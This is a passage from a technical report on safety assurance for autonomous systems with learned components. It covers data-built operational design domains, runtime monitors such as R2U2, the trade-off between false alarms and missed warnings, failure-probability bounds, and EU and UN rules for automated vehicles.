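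The limits on all variables together describe the operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system is specifically designed to function. These conditions include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar definition for any AI-based system.

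The description consists of a taxonomy, which lists the variables and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the variables depend on each other. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. Experts usually write both early in development, when they know least about how the variables interact.

Christensen and colleagues propose building the domain from recorded operations instead:

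1. Set some of the records aside for step 5 and remove near-duplicates from the rest.
2. Place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) on each remaining record. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide bells and isolated records get narrow ones.
3. Combine the bells into one affinity, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). A condition that scores 0.6 from one record and 0.5 from another has an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
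4. If a condition known to lie outside the domain scores too high, shrink the bells that contribute most until its affinity falls below a chosen maximum.
5. Choose the threshold from the records set aside, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share ε of legitimate conditions. Every condition with an affinity at or above the threshold belongs to the domain.

The share ε sets the maximum acceptable loss of availability. With ε at 10 per cent, up to a tenth of ordinary operation may fall outside the domain, as long as future conditions resemble the recorded ones.

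They tried the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 recorded states) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925). At ε = 10 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the test states that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. However, it accepted only 59 per cent of the states in the vertical system's domain and 46 per cent in the horizontal system's, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of either domain.

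In another experiment, they removed a region from the vertical system's domain. A convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the remaining records, accepted 55 per cent of the test states in the removed region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, and this fell to 0.55 per cent when they gave it examples from that region as forbidden conditions.

The main weakness is that the records show where the system has operated, not where it is safe. The method will include a dangerous condition if aircraft often flew in it, and leave out a harmless one if they never did. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the safety of the domain as a separate question. Engineers can answer that question with a failure map, by keeping only the recorded conditions that also lie on the safe side of the boundary, with a buffer, and testing the unvisited conditions that operators would like to add.

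### When a monitor should act

A runtime monitor repeatedly compares the system's present condition with the map. It has to act before the margin runs out, because any fallback takes time. If the margin can fall by at most r per second and the fallback takes T seconds, the monitor should trigger when

μ(x) − κσ(x) ≤ rT,

where μ is the predicted margin, σ is its standard deviation and κ sets the buffer.

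Suppose the drone with a 12 m/s limit takes two minutes to land and the wind can rise by 1 m/s per minute, so the monitor must trigger a landing at 10 m/s. If the operator also uses 10 m/s as the take-off limit, so that no drone takes off only to land again, the grounded time doubles to about 1,760 hours a year.

The fallback can be milder than a full stop. The affinity measure used by Christensen and colleagues falls gradually as conditions move away from the records, so engineers can define several warning zones, each with a stronger response than the last. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example of a mild response. A car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and approach, which may allow its vision system to recognise the object.

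The same report warns that the monitor itself makes mistakes. A car restricted to clear weather has to detect fog, and if it does so with a learned vision component, it will sometimes be wrong about whether it is inside its domain. Detecting unfamiliar objects is also unreliable, because a network learns only the features it needed in training and may miss an object that differs from the training examples in other ways.

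### False alarms and missed warnings

Making a monitor more sensitive reduces late and missed warnings but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a taxiing aircraft once a second. In safe conditions, 0.1 per cent of its readings wrongly indicate danger, and in dangerous conditions, 95 per cent correctly do. To reduce false alarms, engineers can require several readings in a row to indicate danger before the monitor acts.

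| Bad readings required | False alarms | Average time to a correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 per hour | 1.1 s |
| 2 | one in 280 hours | 2.2 s |
| 3 | one in 32 years | 3.3 s |

At 5 m/s, each extra reading uses up about 5 m of runway. Even with two readings, most alarms are false if real danger is rare. If danger arises once in 1,000 hours, the crew gets between three and four false alarms for every real one and may start to ignore the alarms.

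These figures assume that errors are independent from one second to the next. But a shadow or a smear on the lens can spoil every image for a minute, and then three bad readings are hardly stronger evidence than one. Engineers therefore need to measure how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

During automated parking, a car may appear to leave its operational design domain when it hasn't, for example because of a brief positioning error. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows the car to continue its trip once the system confirms that it is still inside the domain.

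### From SYSAI's maps to the R2U2 monitor

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) connects NASA's mapping tool SYSAI to an on-board monitor called R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit). It uses the simulated aircraft that follows a runway's centre line by camera. In normal operation, a switch passes the neural network's estimate of the aircraft's position to the controller. When R2U2 detects a serious violation, it can turn the switch to a fallback, such as estimating the position from speed and heading, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, inspired this arrangement.

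SYSAI's maps supply thresholds for the monitor's rules. In one experiment, He et al. varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centre line. With a limit of 30 feet, almost no runs succeeded. With a limit of 40 feet, about half succeeded, and success was more common when the aircraft started left of the line. A monitor that enforced the 30-foot limit would interrupt nearly every run, while a very wide limit would let the aircraft leave the runway without an alarm.

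R2U2 checks its rules once or ten times a second. Many of them describe behaviour over time:

- It tolerates a heading estimate outside the range of −10 to 10 degrees for less than two seconds, because the controller corrects such brief errors.
- It can limit these brief errors to three in 20 seconds.
- It raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds, which may mean that the aircraft is heading for the edge of the runway.

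The rule for a dirty lens makes the most direct use of a map. SYSAI mapped the parts of the image where a dark spot is dangerous. The monitor locates any obstruction with a conventional algorithm, compares its location with this risk map, calculates a weighted risk score and checks whether a high score persists. It ignores darkness at night, which would otherwise look like a blocked camera.

He and colleagues argue that this avoids the many false alarms of a monitor that reacts to any spot above a certain size. That is plausible, but they report no rates for false alarms or missed warnings, and they tested the aircraft only in a flight simulator. The risk map is also specific to one network, so the engineers would have to redo it after retraining.

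### What a map can support as evidence

An approval authority needs a claim it can examine. A failure map and a weighted set of tests support the claim that, under a stated simulator and operating distribution, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. Dietrich and colleagues bounded the failure probability of a small simulated drone at 0.0138 with 99.9999 per cent confidence.

In its 2026 article on rare failures, DNV stresses that such a guarantee holds only if the simulator or test rig represents the real system well enough, the operating distribution is appropriate, and the tests meet the statistical conditions behind the formula. The confidence level covers only random sampling error, so engineers need separate evidence for the simulator and the operating distribution.

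The claim must also match the way people will use the system. If operators rely on limits and a monitor, the failure probability has to include the cases in which these do not work. Let q be the chance that a flight leaves its limits and m the chance that the monitor misses this. Then

P = (1 − q)p₁ + q[m p₂ + (1 − m)p₃],

where p₁ is the chance of failure inside the limits, p₂ the chance outside them without a warning, and p₃ the chance during the fallback.

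Suppose the map gives a failure probability of p₁ = 0.00002 for flights inside the limits. One flight in 100 leaves the limits, the monitor misses one in 50 of these, and half of the missed flights fail. One in 1,000 fallbacks also fails. The total failure probability is 0.00013, more than six times p₁, and missed warnings cause about three quarters of it. A better monitor would therefore lower the total, but further tests inside the limits would hardly change it.

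### What the rules for vehicles require

The European Commission's 2022 regulation, still in force with amendments, contains an explicit boundary for one common scenario. When another road user cuts in, a fully automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the relative speed, β the vehicle's braking deceleration, ρ its reaction time of 0.1 seconds and τ the time it needs to reach full braking. The first term is the stopping distance v²/(2β) divided by the speed. Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have a less demanding limit because they cannot brake as hard.

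| Relative speed | Belted passengers (6 m/s²) | Standing or unbelted passengers (2.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

At 60 km/h, 1.64 seconds is a gap of 27 m. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, but it applies regardless of the weather. A vehicle that can brake at only 3 m/s² on snow cannot meet the limit for belted passengers by braking alone. Its manufacturer would have to exclude such roads from the operational design domain, find another way to avoid the collision, or document different assumptions and show that they leave no unreasonable risk.

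Beyond the listed scenarios, manufacturers must generate others that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and document how they did so. The regulation doesn't specify how many tests to run, near the cut-in boundary or elsewhere. A footnote gives an indicative target for overall risk that an authority could consider, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night.

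The March 2026 amendment on automated parking is stricter about collisions and more specific about tests. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in its path. Testers place the smallest road user the system can detect at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and within a metre of the point where a ramp reaches its full slope. These are sensible places to look for a failure boundary, because a curve or a change of slope can hide an object until the car is close. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

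In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

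The new UN regulation requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this as a general concept, not a number. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would be preferred. A manufacturer could therefore use a bound from a failure map as part of its argument, but would still have to show how that bound compares with human driving.

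The proposed guidance also includes boundary tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's evidence, can be run inside, at the boundary of or outside the operational design domain. A proposal by the engineering society SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors ask for variations in starting conditions and parameter ranges at those boundaries. Such tests are useful, but the edge of the declared domain is not necessarily the failure boundary. If the manufacturer has left a wide buffer between the two, every test at the edge may pass without showing how much margin remains.

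In April 2026 the European Commission proposed new wording on what counts as "sufficient" testing of a vehicle's fallback response. The proposed text, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios and drops earlier references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. Deliberately chosen scenarios can cover more varied situations than a random sample, but they do not give a failure probability unless the manufacturer also knows how often each situation occurs.

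### Aviation and ships

EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation includes continuous safety assessment in service and learning assurance, which covers how developers train and check a component. Christensen and colleagues offer the domain they built from data as evidence for both. They had to choose their own limit on the affinity of forbidden conditions, because aviation's Development Assurance Levels, which grade components by how serious their failure would be, don't specify one.

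The International Maritime Organization has taken a goal-based approach to autonomous ships, in which rules set the goals a ship must meet and designers show how it meets them. A designer could include a failure map in that demonstration, using the ship's own routes, weather and traffic as the operating distribution.

### Precise numbers and weak assumptions

A number such as 0.0138 looks more certain than it is, and the problem gets worse as the number gets smaller. Suppose a simulation campaign supports a bound of one failure in a million, but the engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator is wrong and the true failure probability is one in 100. Their overall estimate should then be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound. Ten times as many simulated runs might reduce the bound to one in 10 million, and a reader who saw only the bound would think the system had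 become ten times safer, but the overall estimate would barely change.

DNV answers that stated assumptions can be examined, challenged and updated, unlike a claim such as "we tested a lot". Engineers can compare the simulator with real tests, the operating distribution with service records, and the claimed failure rate with the observed rate. If a manufacturer claims at most one failure in 10,000 trips, 50,000 trips should produce no more than five on average. If the claim were true, twelve or more failures would occur in only about one in 200 sets of 50,000 trips, so an authority that saw twelve would have good reason to reject it.

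This answer works best when failures are frequent enough to count. At the European footnote's indicative rate, a fleet that drives a million hours a year would have an average of one death every ten years. Several years without a death could not show whether the true rate was that or twice as high. The authority would have to judge the assumptions from less serious events, such as near misses and triggered fallbacks, and would have to assume how those events relate to deaths.

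It also works only for assumptions that someone has written down. The National Academies point out that nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the safety of a learned component depends on it behaving smoothly between the examples. A safety case that relies on a map should state this assumption next to the failure probability. It should also include the repeated tests run across the boundary to check for a jump, and the exploratory tests run to find failures elsewhere.
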